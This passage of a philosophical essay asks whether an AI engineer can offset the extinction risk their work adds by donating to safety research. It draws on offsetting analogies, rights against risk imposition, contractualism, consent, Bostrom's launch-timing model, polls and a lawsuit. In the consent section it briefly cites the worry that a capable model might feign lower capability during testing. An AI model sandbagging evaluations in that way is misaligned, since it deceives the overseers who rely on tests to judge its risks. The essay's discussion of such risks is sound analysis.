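Research that makes the engineer's own company's system safer has the best claim to count. John and colleagues say that a factory owner who puts a filter on the smokestack prevents the harm instead of making up for it elsewhere. The comparison is closest if the research corrects what the engineer personally built. If it corrects a colleague's mistake, it counts only because the two are carrying out one plan together. There is also a danger that a safer system may be easier to sell and the company may release it sooner, much as a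 boater who fits a filter might then take longer trips.

The third row is more surprising. Barry and Cullity count the new stoves as forestalling because they reduce what other people add, even though the families go on cooking. Safety research can also count as forestalling rather than cleaning the river, even though the researchers stop nobody from building anything. If a rival uses a new control method before it releases a system, the method prevents a risk that the rival would have imposed, so on their view the engineer gets no credit. The engineer would get full credit if the same researchers found the same flaw a month after the release. It is hard to believe that so much depends on the date, especially since fixing the flaw early would be better for everyone.

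Berkey's rule avoids this result by allowing the engineer to count the improvement in the rival's system, provided the engineer spends at least as much as it would cost to remove an equal danger that already exists. But perhaps nobody knows how to remove such a danger. If no amount of research could remove it from existing systems, the engineer would be like a boater in a world without extractors, and no campaign against a rival could make the engineer's work permissible.

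Campaigns against a single rival do worst, because they fail the Attributional Baseline and may also fail Deigan's constraint if each company's system threatens a separate disaster. Yet Stefánsson's one exception to the complaint about carbon offsets is a case of this kind. If your neighbour is about to drive the same route as you at the same speed in a similar car, you can pay the neighbour to stay at home and then drive yourself. The payment may prevent the very harm that your drive would cause. Similarly, a donation that stops a rival from releasing a nearly identical system may best match the engineer's own risk. It gets no credit under the Attributional Baseline because that test depends on whose conduct would have caused the harm, whereas Stefánsson asks who would have suffered it.

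A campaign for a law that slows down every company would reduce both the danger from the engineer's own company and the danger from others. Barry and Cullity could count only the first reduction. This gives the engineer a reason to support laws that would restrict their own work, even where a campaign against competitors would be cheaper.

### Whether a wealthy donor already owed the money

Being paid to clean the river is one way to acquire a duty that the Moralized Baseline takes into account, but there may be others. Hill's *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting* describes a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have already fired into a crowd. Someone recklessly fires the gun to see how it works, and leaves the switch on just long enough to save one person for each person they kill. Dissolving the bullets is sequestering, because they were already in the air, and the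 expected number of deaths is the same as if the person had done nothing, but firing the gun is still plainly wrong.

One explanation is that anyone who can save lives by flipping a switch, without any sacrifice, must do so, and the shooter therefore gets no credit for it. Hill points out that the boater's extractor also works by a switch. If running it takes no sacrifice, the boater should have run it anyway and gets no credit either. So Barry and Cullity must either condemn the boater they set out to defend or excuse the shooter. Hill would condemn both, partly because the boater could find another pastime that doesn't give anyone cancer.

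Barry and Cullity could avoid this problem by making the extractor expensive, since people need not always pay a large sum to protect others. But then the answer depends on how rich the donor is. If a one-in-a-million reduction costs $20,000, an engineer with $100,000 in savings would give up a fifth of that money. An investor with a billion dollars would give up 0.002 per cent, which is almost as easy as flipping a switch. If the investor was already obliged to make that donation, the baseline chance of catastrophe is 9.9999 per cent, and an investor who donates but also speeds up AI imposes a one-in-a-million risk on everyone.

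The investor could try to give more than they owe. Suppose they have a duty to give $10 million a year to AI safety. If every dollar does equal good, they would have to give $10,020,000 to offset work like the engineer's, while an engineer who owed nothing could do it for $20,000. The investor can easily afford the extra $20,000. It is harder to know how much they owe, and people who want to justify continuing to invest have a motive to underestimate it.

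Ordinary engineers may owe money too. An engineer who still has to make up for past work can't use the same donation to offset this year's work. If an engineer pledged unconditionally to support AI safety before taking the job, keeping the pledge doesn't count as an offset either, just as the extraction that the residents paid for doesn't. But if the engineer promised to give only to make up for working on AI, they had no independent duty to give, and the donation can still count.

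A more common case is the engineer who already gives $20,000 a year to a malaria charity and switches the money to AI safety. This donation may count under the Moralized Baseline, as Barry and Cullity define it, because a general duty to give to good causes isn't a duty to reduce AI risk in particular. But the switch leaves the engineer no poorer, and the burden of the offset falls instead on the people the malaria charity would have saved, four to seven of them by Stefánsson's figures.

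## Russian roulette with a stranger: whether people have a right not to be put at risk

Someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, takes this kind of case from Judith Thomson and argues that the player acted wrongly and also violated the stranger's rights. No amount of fun could justify the game, a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could punish the player.

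Nobody was hurt, so the right in question cannot be the right not to be harmed. The rights premise in the case against the engineer also depends on a right that can be violated without harm, since the engineer's work will almost certainly harm nobody. Whether a donation could satisfy that right depends on exactly what the right protects people from.

### Wronging people without hurting them

Someone who thinks that only harm can wrong people could say that the player behaved terribly but did not wrong the stranger, or that risk is itself a harm. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, reports that several authors have recently defended the second view. In Rowe's example, a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian, who never notices. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes two versions of the view. In the first, risk is harmful because of its consequences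 for the people who bear it. This version cannot explain what is wrong with shooting at someone who sleeps through it. In the second, a person at risk is already worse off, because the risk frustrates their preferences or sets back their interest in autonomy.

The philosopher John Oberdiek defends the appeal to autonomy. As the legal scholar Anthony Sebok explains, Oberdiek thinks that if it is wrong to put people at risk, it is wrong whether or not an injury follows, so the victim's distress cannot be what makes it wrong. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Oberdiek argues that risk damages an interest in autonomy that goes beyond a person's body, property and peace of mind. On this view, risk takes away safe options. While Beth is swerving down the road, walking on that pavement is not a safe option for Adam, whether he knows it or not. The sleeping stranger loses the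 option of staying safely in bed.

This account has trouble with people who are already in danger. If somebody else is aiming a gun at the bed, staying there is unsafe anyway, so a second player seems to take away no safe option. Oberdiek could reply that options can be more or less safe. But then the stranger's complaint is mainly about how likely they are to die, and the loss of options adds little to it.

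*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) holds that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, which McCarthy calls the Risk Thesis. McCarthy measures how much a risk burdens someone by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a 10-unit harm is as bad as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a 100-unit harm, or the certainty of a 1-unit harm. In McCarthy's terms, a risk makes people "prospectively worse off", which is close to what Barry and Cullity mean by worsening someone's prospect.

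In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes each person as having a moral boundary that others may cross with consent. He asks why people shouldn't also be allowed to cross it without consent, as long as they fully compensate the victim. One reason is that we fear some acts even if we know we would be compensated. The sleeping stranger feels no fear, but people would be afraid if they knew that roulette players visited bedrooms at night.

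Another of Nozick's reasons applies directly to offsetting. Suppose the engineer would pay up to $50,000 a year for permission to do the job, and the people at risk would accept a $20,000 donation that exactly cancelled the added risk. If they bargained, they would probably settle on a figure in between. If the engineer may work and offset without bargaining, the others end up no better off and the engineer keeps the whole $30,000 gain. So even people whose prospects are no worse could complain that the engineer set the price alone.

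Nozick adds that a rule allowing people to cause harm only if they compensate the victims would in effect forbid any harm that nobody can compensate for. Extinction is such a harm, because nobody would be left to receive the money. The engineer therefore has to reduce the risk in advance.

### Why a right against every risk seems to forbid driving

Almost everything we do puts someone at risk. Smith's example is making toast, which could start a fire that kills a neighbour. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm 2016) discusses the objection that a right not to be put at risk would rule out all ordinary activities. This objection can rest on harms that might happen tonight, such as the fire, whereas MacAskill and Mogensen's Paralysis Argument depends on effects centuries from now.

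One reply is that we have a right only against high risks. McCarthy reports that Thomson considered and rejected this reply. Smith shows one problem with it using a safer version of the game. The player picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, so the chance of killing the stranger is one in 600,000. If the right covered only risks above one in 500,000, the player would not violate it, yet playing for fun still seems just as impossible to justify.

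McCarthy gives another objection, adapted from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie. A man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour faces a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. If the threshold lies between those two figures, he would violate someone's rights only by using the pond, although using the river causes 100,000 times as many expected deaths. Under the same threshold, the engineer would violate no one's rights even without donating, because the work adds only one in a million to each person's risk.

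McCarthy instead keeps the right against all risks but lets people infringe it for a good enough reason. In a case he uses to explain Thomson's view of rights, I need some of your medicine to save my life while you are away on holiday. I may take it, but I owe you compensation, which suggests that you still had a right to it. McCarthy proposes a sliding scale for risks, where greater risks need more good to justify them. The pleasure of a drive justifies the small risk of ordinary driving. Speeding usually needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital. Exposing somebody to high levels of radiation is normally wrong however much good it would do.

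On the theory that people have a right not to be put at risk, even a drive with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a passer-by infringes that person's rights. Thomson thought this was a reason to reject the theory, and Smith objects that rights cannot be worth much if wanting toast outweighs them. McCarthy suspects this reaction is left over from the mistaken idea that rights are absolute.

McCarthy's theory has more trouble explaining why roulette is worse than driving. Suppose a pleasant Sunday drive has a one-in-a-million chance of killing Jones, who lives along the route. Russian roulette with a million chambers would put Jones at the same risk, and the player might enjoy it just as much as the driver enjoys the drive. McCarthy suggests that the game is harder to justify because the player intends the risk, while the driver only foresees it.

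Intentions may make some difference, but they do not explain why we would punish someone for playing very safe roulette with a stranger and not for using a toaster. Smith gives two counterexamples. In the first, the player's toaster is broken, and somebody offers to make them a slice of toast if they play a round. The player wants only the toast, but playing for toast is hardly better than playing for the thrill. In the second, someone who doesn't want toast switches on the toaster just to put a neighbour at a tiny risk. That is nasty, but it would be absurd to punish them for it.

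Smith's own explanation is that "risk" can mean either the probability of harm or whether harm would be a *normal* outcome, one that needs no special explanation. If the stranger died in a game of roulette, nobody would wonder how it happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If making toast led to a neighbour's death, people would ask about faulty wiring, a gas leak or a missing alarm. Smith thinks we have a right that others not do things that could harm us in the normal course of events, however low the probability.

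This makes the engineer's case depend on how an AI catastrophe would come about. Suppose people build systems far more capable than themselves without any reliable way to control them. If losing control of such a system would hardly need explaining, the engineer is like the player with 100,000 revolvers. If a catastrophe would require an unlikely series of failures, the engineer is more like someone making toast. We can't tell which from a 10 per cent estimate, because an outcome can be both normal and improbable.

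It is not obvious why normality should matter so much. Smith suggests that when harm depends on a further, abnormal event, the person who acted is not fully responsible for it. But the theory has an uncomfortable result. Smith allows that if someone fenced off the river and forbade people to go near it, pouring the chemical in might violate nobody's rights, even if it were still more likely than not that someone would climb the fence and die.

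One can also answer the objection about driving by judging the whole practice instead of each trip. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that we may expose people to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. People who live beside roads usually benefit from driving too, or at least from deliveries, while the roulette player gives the stranger nothing in return. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) balances a right not to be exposed to risks without sufficient reason against a limited right to do things that impose some risk on others.

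In AI, a small number of people impose the risk and eight billion bear it, so the exchange is fair only if the benefits reach nearly everyone. Even then, the benefits would be worth more to some people than to others. A patient with an incurable disease may have more to gain from faster progress than a healthy child. On Hansson's view, the engineer's donation would help by making the whole exchange better for the people at risk, but matching the engineer's own share of the risk would have no special importance.

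### Justifying a risk to each person

*Contractualists* such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon think an act is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that everyone affected has reason to accept. They compare one person's objection with another's and do not add them up, so the claims of any number of people with mild headaches cannot outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death.

This is difficult to apply to risk because nobody knows in advance who will have the strongest objection. *Ex ante* contractualists, among whom Smith cites Johann Frick, consider each person's prospects beforehand and discount their objection by the probability of harm. *Ex post* contractualists consider the people who are actually harmed. Aaron James describes the resulting dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). The ex post view makes most public policy hard to justify, since nearly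 any large project is likely to kill somebody. It is unclear whether the ex ante view recommends anything different from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

In the river case, an ex ante contractualist considers each of a million people's objections to a one-in-a-million risk, and none of them may outweigh the cost of disposing of the chemical safely. An ex post contractualist expects someone to die and considers that person's objection. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, criticises the ex ante view for making too much depend on who the victims are. If a test showed in advance which resident would die, that resident's objection would become overwhelming, though the number of deaths would be the same. Suikkanen's compromise counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with. Endörfer adds that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why we owe compensation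 to the victims of useful but risky practices.

The two views give almost the same result for the engineer. If a million people drink from the river and their risks are independent, the chance that somebody dies is about 63 per cent, far higher than any individual's chance. But in the engineer's example everyone lives or dies together, so the chance that the work kills somebody equals the chance that it kills any given person, one in a million. If ex post contractualists also discount an outcome by its probability, both views treat the objections of eight billion people as no stronger than Jones's objection to a Sunday drive. This looks more like a flaw in contractualism than a defence of the engineer. McCarthy's theory avoids it by letting many people's rights combine into a stronger constraint, although McCarthy admits that how rights combine is notoriously unclear.

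In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012) argues that cost-benefit analysis is the only method currently available for deciding which useful but risky acts to allow. Her opponents often say that conduct is wrong if it harms people and breaches a duty of care. Fried replies that they either do not say what the duty requires or work it out by weighing costs against benefits. She also thinks they wrongly treat imposing a risk and causing a harm as different kinds of conduct, when they are the same conduct seen at different times.

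McCarthy's sliding scale is vulnerable to this criticism because it relies on intuition to decide how much good is enough. It still differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because McCarthy thinks the good probably has to be much greater than the burden, and that some burdens may be too great for any good to justify. Fried might answer that McCarthy is still adding up benefits and burdens, only with special weights.

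Even if Fried is right, the donation would not help justify the engineer's work. If society is willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death, the 8,000 expected deaths from the work would cost $80 billion a year. The work and the donation look acceptable together because the donation prevents as many deaths, but a cost-benefit analyst would assess them separately because the engineer can donate without doing the work. The work would then fail unless it produced more than $80 billion a year in benefits.

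Fried also doubts that philosophers' favourite examples are a good guide to risk. They tend to involve an identifiable victim and harm at close range, and people may be reacting to those features. The sleeping stranger example has both. Russian roulette also has no benefit, so people on every side of the debate would ban it. The harder question is how much risk to accept from useful work, which includes much of the work that speeds up AI.

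### Taking a bullet out of someone else's gun

The stranger might complain that the player made their death more likely, or that the player had no right to gamble with their life. An exact offset answers the first complaint but not the second. To see which matters more, suppose a murderer has fixed a six-chamber revolver above the stranger's bed, loaded it with two bullets, and will spin the cylinder and fire once by remote control. The player has time to remove one bullet. The player also has a five-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet, and would enjoy playing Russian roulette with the stranger's life.

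| What the player does | Chance that the murderer's gun fires a bullet | Chance that the player's gun does | Stranger's chance of being shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 in 6 | None | 33.3% |
| Plays | 2 in 6 | 1 in 5 | 46.7% |
| Removes a bullet | 1 in 6 | None | 16.7% |
| Removes a bullet and plays | 1 in 6 | 1 in 5 | 33.3% |

A player who removes a bullet and then plays leaves the stranger's chances unchanged. If the stranger only has a right not to have worse overall prospects than if the player had stayed away, the stranger has no complaint. That is very hard to believe. Perhaps, as with Hill's switch, the player gets no credit for removing the bullet because it is so easy. But suppose removing it cost the player $100,000, which nobody could demand. Firing the second gun still seems wrong, and having spent the money does not seem to justify it.

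It doesn't follow that offsets never work. Deigan would also condemn the player, because the murderer's shot and the player's shot are separate threats, like the two bombs under the house. So suppose there is only the murderer's gun, and the player, who collects old ammunition, replaces an antique bullet in it with a modern one. The stranger's chance of being shot is still one in three, and nobody fires an extra shot. The player may have been callous, and has supplied a bullet that might kill. But it is much less clear that the player has gambled with the stranger's life, because the murderer was already doing that. If the player hasn't, then the stranger's right is mainly a right not to be the target of someone's gamble, as in the game with the second gun, rather than a right against every contribution to danger.

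The engineer acts with others. If the danger from AI depends mainly on how well prepared the world is, then doing the engineer's work and donating to improve preparation is like exchanging bullets in one gun. If the engineer's company is building a separate system that could kill everyone by itself, then helping to release it is more like helping to fire a second gun. Paying to make a rival's system safer would then be like taking the bullet out of the murderer's gun, and would not answer the complaint.

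Unlike the player, the engineer does something useful and donates out of concern for the people at risk, which makes the engineer's attitude more respectful. But a player who paid $100,000 to remove a bullet would also have shown concern for the stranger, and that concern would not make the second shot any easier to justify.

### When thousands of people each add a little

If 50,000 people each did work that added one in a million to the chance of catastrophe, and the risks simply added up, the chance would rise from 10 to 15 per cent. That increase amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Yet each of the 50,000 would put any given person at no more risk than the Sunday drive puts Jones. If we judge each person's work separately, whether by a threshold or by the ex ante objection of one person at a time, we have to excuse all 50,000.

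Part of the mistake is looking only at the risk to each person. McCarthy suspects that we do not take small risks to very large numbers of people seriously enough. An engineer whose work added one in ten billion to everyone's annual risk of death would cause 0.8 expected deaths a year. One engineer's contribution is therefore serious even if nobody else does the same.

Contractualists can also avoid excusing everyone by asking what principle people could accept for all such workers. Anyone could reasonably reject a principle that let all 50,000 work without offsetting, because it would raise their own chance of death by five percentage points. A principle that required each worker to offset exactly would be harder to reject, since the chance would stay at 10 per cent. But if all 50,000 donated and worked elsewhere, and the later donations did as much good as the first, the chance would fall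 to 5 per cent. People at risk could therefore ask for a principle that required this instead, and the workers would have to show that leaving their jobs was too much to demand.

James also discusses this kind of problem in *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2017). A review in Jotwell opens with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's observation that tort law grew up around isolated wrongs such as assaults and slanders, while the courts of his day were busy with railways and factories. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), a response to James, describes *systemic* risks as those produced by people's connected actions, where no action is wrong in itself and each contributes negligibly to the risk. People often have good reason to take part in such activities, but they are jointly responsible for regulating the risks and distributing them fairly. For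 James, fairness requires taking the precautions that are reasonably available, so that each person at risk can expect the benefits to compare favourably with the burdens.

On this view, it matters less whether the engineer's donation matches their share of the risk. An engineer who offsets that share exactly may still fail in a shared duty if the industry neglects an obvious precaution and the engineer does nothing about it. Another engineer might do their part without donating, for instance by pressing for outside tests of new systems or organising a statement like "Pacing the Frontier".

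But James's account fits AI only if each person's work is innocent on its own, and work that adds 8,000 expected deaths a year may not be. It also works best where some institution can make everyone take precautions, and few experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected institutions to keep up with AI. Where nobody enforces speed limits or tests brakes, even careful drivers may have to drive less than they could in a well-regulated town. Engineers may likewise have to do less to speed up AI until rules bind their competitors too.

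## A taxi driver and a surgeon: consent to AI risk and what could replace it

People who have a right against being put at risk can give it up, so a passenger who agrees to a dangerous shortcut cannot complain afterwards that the driver risked their life. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks for such consent. You are in the back with two of your family when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, so you would of course say no.

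Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. He sees three differences, and thinks each gave Altman more reason than the driver to hold back. The driver knew the odds, but nobody had a reliable estimate for GPT-5. Eight billion lives were at stake instead of four. Altman had also asked few or none of the people he might be endangering, whereas the driver asked the passengers.

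But a new AI model may also do vastly more good than saving five minutes. People who would go ahead without asking for consent usually argue from that benefit.

### How much risk is too much

Some risks are too small to require anyone's consent. Häggström would not object to a 10⁻³⁰ chance that GPT-5 would end civilisation, because crossing a street is probably more dangerous to the world. A small act can have large effects, as when a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. A one-in-a-million chance is different because it would mean 8,000 expected deaths, the same number that a year of the engineer's work adds.

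Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not think it settles the matter, since decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. If 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Häggström now considers that argument unnecessary, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

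The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each of us name the highest chance of extinction we would accept in return for the benefits of AI. According to Häggström, Aaronson calls this number a Faust parameter and puts his own at 2 per cent, reasoning that other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them.

Häggström warns against applying such a number to one release at a time. If OpenAI could run a 2 per cent risk with GPT-5, it could do so again with GPT-6, and its competitors could do so with each of their models. After a few dozen releases, he says, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. His arithmetic is right. The chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of extinction is 18 per cent after ten releases and first exceeds 50 per cent after 35.

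This calculation assumes that each release carries a separate, independent risk. Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance that the usual way of building AI has a flaw that will make the first release kill everyone, and that otherwise every release is safe. Then 35 releases are no more dangerous than one. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since companies use similar methods but keep building more capable systems.

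Aaronson's 2 per cent was for AI development as a whole, so it limits the combined risk of all releases. If there were 35 equally risky releases, each could carry a risk of about one in 1,700. Alternatively, 20,000 people could do work like the engineer's for a year before their combined contribution to the risk reached 2 per cent. But this is only the risk that Aaronson would accept. Nobody has asked his neighbours, who may have lower limits.

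### Why we cannot ask everybody

In medicine, patients give informed consent when they understand the risks of a treatment and agree to it, knowing that they may refuse. Häggström thinks this idea does not transfer well to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead. Even if only one person in a million objected to the engineer's work, there would be 8,000 vetoes. But if people have no veto, some will bear the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström cites Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks we should not call such an arrangement informed consent, because people cannot opt out.

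Even someone eager to accept the risks of AI could not know what they were agreeing to. The taxi driver can tell the passengers that the risk is 1 per cent, but an AI company can only guess. Häggström points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a clever enough model might pretend to be less capable during testing.

One could conclude that consent is the wrong standard for risks this widespread, or look for a substitute that respects people in some of the same ways. The obvious candidates are hypothetical consent, a democratic decision and compensation.

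### Surgery for people who will otherwise die

A surgeon may operate without permission on an unconscious accident victim who will die without surgery, because the victim would almost certainly agree if anyone could ask. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) could be used to defend AI development in a similar way. It compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient may live for several months, with a small risk of dying each day. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death but could give the patient many healthy years. Bostrom argues that we are all in the patient's position, since 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

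His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would mean living for about another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

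(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent, although that is still far above Aaronson's 2.

Waiting might make superintelligence safer, but people would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

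Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch today. The table applies the formula to the engineer's world, where the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and to a more dangerous one.

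| Chance of catastrophe today | Yearly reduction from safety work | Best delay | Chance of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 5 weeks | 9.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.6 years | 3.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

If safety work achieved nothing, launching immediately would be best even at a 95 per cent risk, because waiting would lead to more deaths without reducing the risk.

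Bostrom adds that people who care less about distant years should wait longer for superintelligence, while people who expect life to be much better after it arrives should usually wait less. He also expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers can work with the finished system, so he favours moving quickly until it exists and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before putting it into general use.

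*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026) also argues from the interests of people now alive. Barnett would accept a year's delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point, because nearly a billion people would die in those ten years. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the total would be about 620 million, but Barnett's verdicts would still hold. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 points. Barnett doubts that it would lower the risk by much, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer mainly through use. Neither Barnett nor Bostrom counts the interests of future generations.

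### What this would mean for the engineer

If Bostrom and Barnett are right about the benefits, the engineer's work may need no offset. At 170,000 deaths a day, 8,000 people die every 68 minutes. If superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of going well and would then save everyone still alive, work that brought it forward by 75 minutes would prevent as many deaths as it added.

An opponent can reply that the engineer would *cause* the 8,000 deaths and would merely fail to prevent the others. If causing harm counts ten times as much, the work must still bring superintelligence forward by only twelve and a half hours. But 50,000 people doing the same work would together add 400 million expected deaths a year. To save as many lives, their year's work would have to bring superintelligence forward by about seven years, and if they all took the year off, they would presumably delay it by only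 about a year. So if each adds a one-in-a-million risk, the benefits would fall far short of justifying the total risk, even if causing harm were no worse than allowing it. With 5,000 such workers, the benefits might be large enough.

### Surgeons still ask

A surgeon relies on hypothetical consent only when the patient cannot answer, but most of the people who would undergo Bostrom's operation can. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objected that Bostrom has a social planner choose when to operate, without considering the patient's own preferences. The commenter added that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand.

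Bostrom could answer that he is only working out what would be good for people. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that what people say they want may differ from what is in their interest. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means that the paper's analysis cannot substitute for people's consent. A doctor who knows that an operation is best for a patient has a reason to recommend it but still needs the patient's permission to perform it.

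It is also unclear whether people would agree. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He accounts for this by making extra years count for less in a life that is already long, but people may differ from his assumptions by far more than he allows. Someone who thinks living another 1,400 years would be only twice as good as living another 40 should refuse any risk above 50 per cent, and someone who thinks it would be only 1 per cent better should refuse almost any risk. Häggström guesses that the average person would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey to settle the question.

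Even people who want only to live as long as possible should disagree about timing. If the risk is 10 per cent and safety work reduces it by a fifth each year, as in one row of the table, a person with 60 years left should want to wait 22 months, while a person with eight years left should not want to wait at all. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to each of their lives, the younger person should refuse any risk above 25 per cent, while the older one could accept up to 71 per cent. Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. He adds that the old may favour delay for their grandchildren's sake, and the young may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

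With ordinary surgery, this disagreement is harmless because each patient can decide for themselves. But superintelligence would affect everybody at once, and whoever chose the date would be gambling with the lives of people who had good reason to choose another. Bostrom recognises the conflict, and suggests that giving extra weight to the worse off would favour going faster. That might be a fair way to settle it, but it would not mean that the people who disagreed had consented.

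Hypothetical consent also depends on the alternatives. A patient who would rather have surgery than die may still refuse if a better surgeon will be available next month. Similarly, people at risk might prefer that the engineer work and donate rather than do neither, especially if they hope for faster cures, but many would rather the engineer worked elsewhere and still donated. If we ask only about the options that suit the engineer, people may seem to consent to something they would reject if given other options.

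Someone who is dying might object that slower progress also puts them at risk without their consent. That is a reasonable complaint against a government that forbids research, since the government stops people who were willing to help. It is a much weaker complaint against an engineer who changes jobs, because nobody needs permission to stop working on AI.

### What people say when someone asks

Pollsters can ask a sample of those affected. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults by telephone and online between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial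 intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27 per cent thought the speed was about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation.

Häggström had already claimed in 2025 that a silent majority, at least in Western countries, wanted to slow the race towards superintelligence. His evidence included a February 2025 report in *Time* that the British public wanted stricter AI rules than its government did.

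These polls make it hard to say that people have tacitly accepted faster AI. But they do not show what people would say about Bostrom's proposal, because the question about speed did not mention extinction or living for centuries. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about losing their job. And Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people the engineer's work puts at risk.

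A defender of hypothetical consent might say that the 64 per cent would change their minds if they understood what they stood to gain, and perhaps many would. But the 35 per cent who were content with the speed, or wanted it faster, might equally change their minds if they understood the danger. Häggström calls it paternalism to override what people say they want on the theory that they truly want something else. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he thinks it is a poor excuse for risking everybody's life.

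### Votes and lawsuits

No large project could go ahead if each of eight billion people could veto it, so Häggström proposes collective consent instead. In his 2025 paper, he calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and says that no such election had yet taken place. In his reply to Bostrom, he says a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

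A democratic decision would bind even the people who voted against it, so it would not amount to consent. But they would at least have had a say, and could try to reverse the decision later. A legislature could also attach conditions, such as a tax on AI companies to fund safety research. An engineer who worked under those conditions could justify the risk to the people exposed to it much better than one who had decided alone how much to donate.

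No government has provided this yet. Congress has not forbidden the engineer's work, but failing to pass a law is a weak form of approval, particularly when most of the public thinks the technology is moving too fast. Voters may also have trouble finding anyone to represent them on AI. Labow reports that 39 per cent of respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job with it, more than trusted either party over the other. American voters also could not authorise a risk for people in Kenya or Brazil, who cannot vote in American elections.

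Some people have explicitly refused to consent to AI risk. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They cited cyberattacks by AI systems and warnings from company leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put the chance of things going very badly at one in four.

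The nonprofits' legal argument does not depend on consent. They accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers. They also say they have had to divert money from other work. The practices they call unlawful include using AI to improve itself and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of the day after the filing, no court had ruled on the claims.

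Nobody elected these groups, so they can refuse only on their own behalf. But they are asking for an order to stop, and a donation from the engineer would not give them that, even if it exactly cancelled the added risk.

### Paying people for the risk

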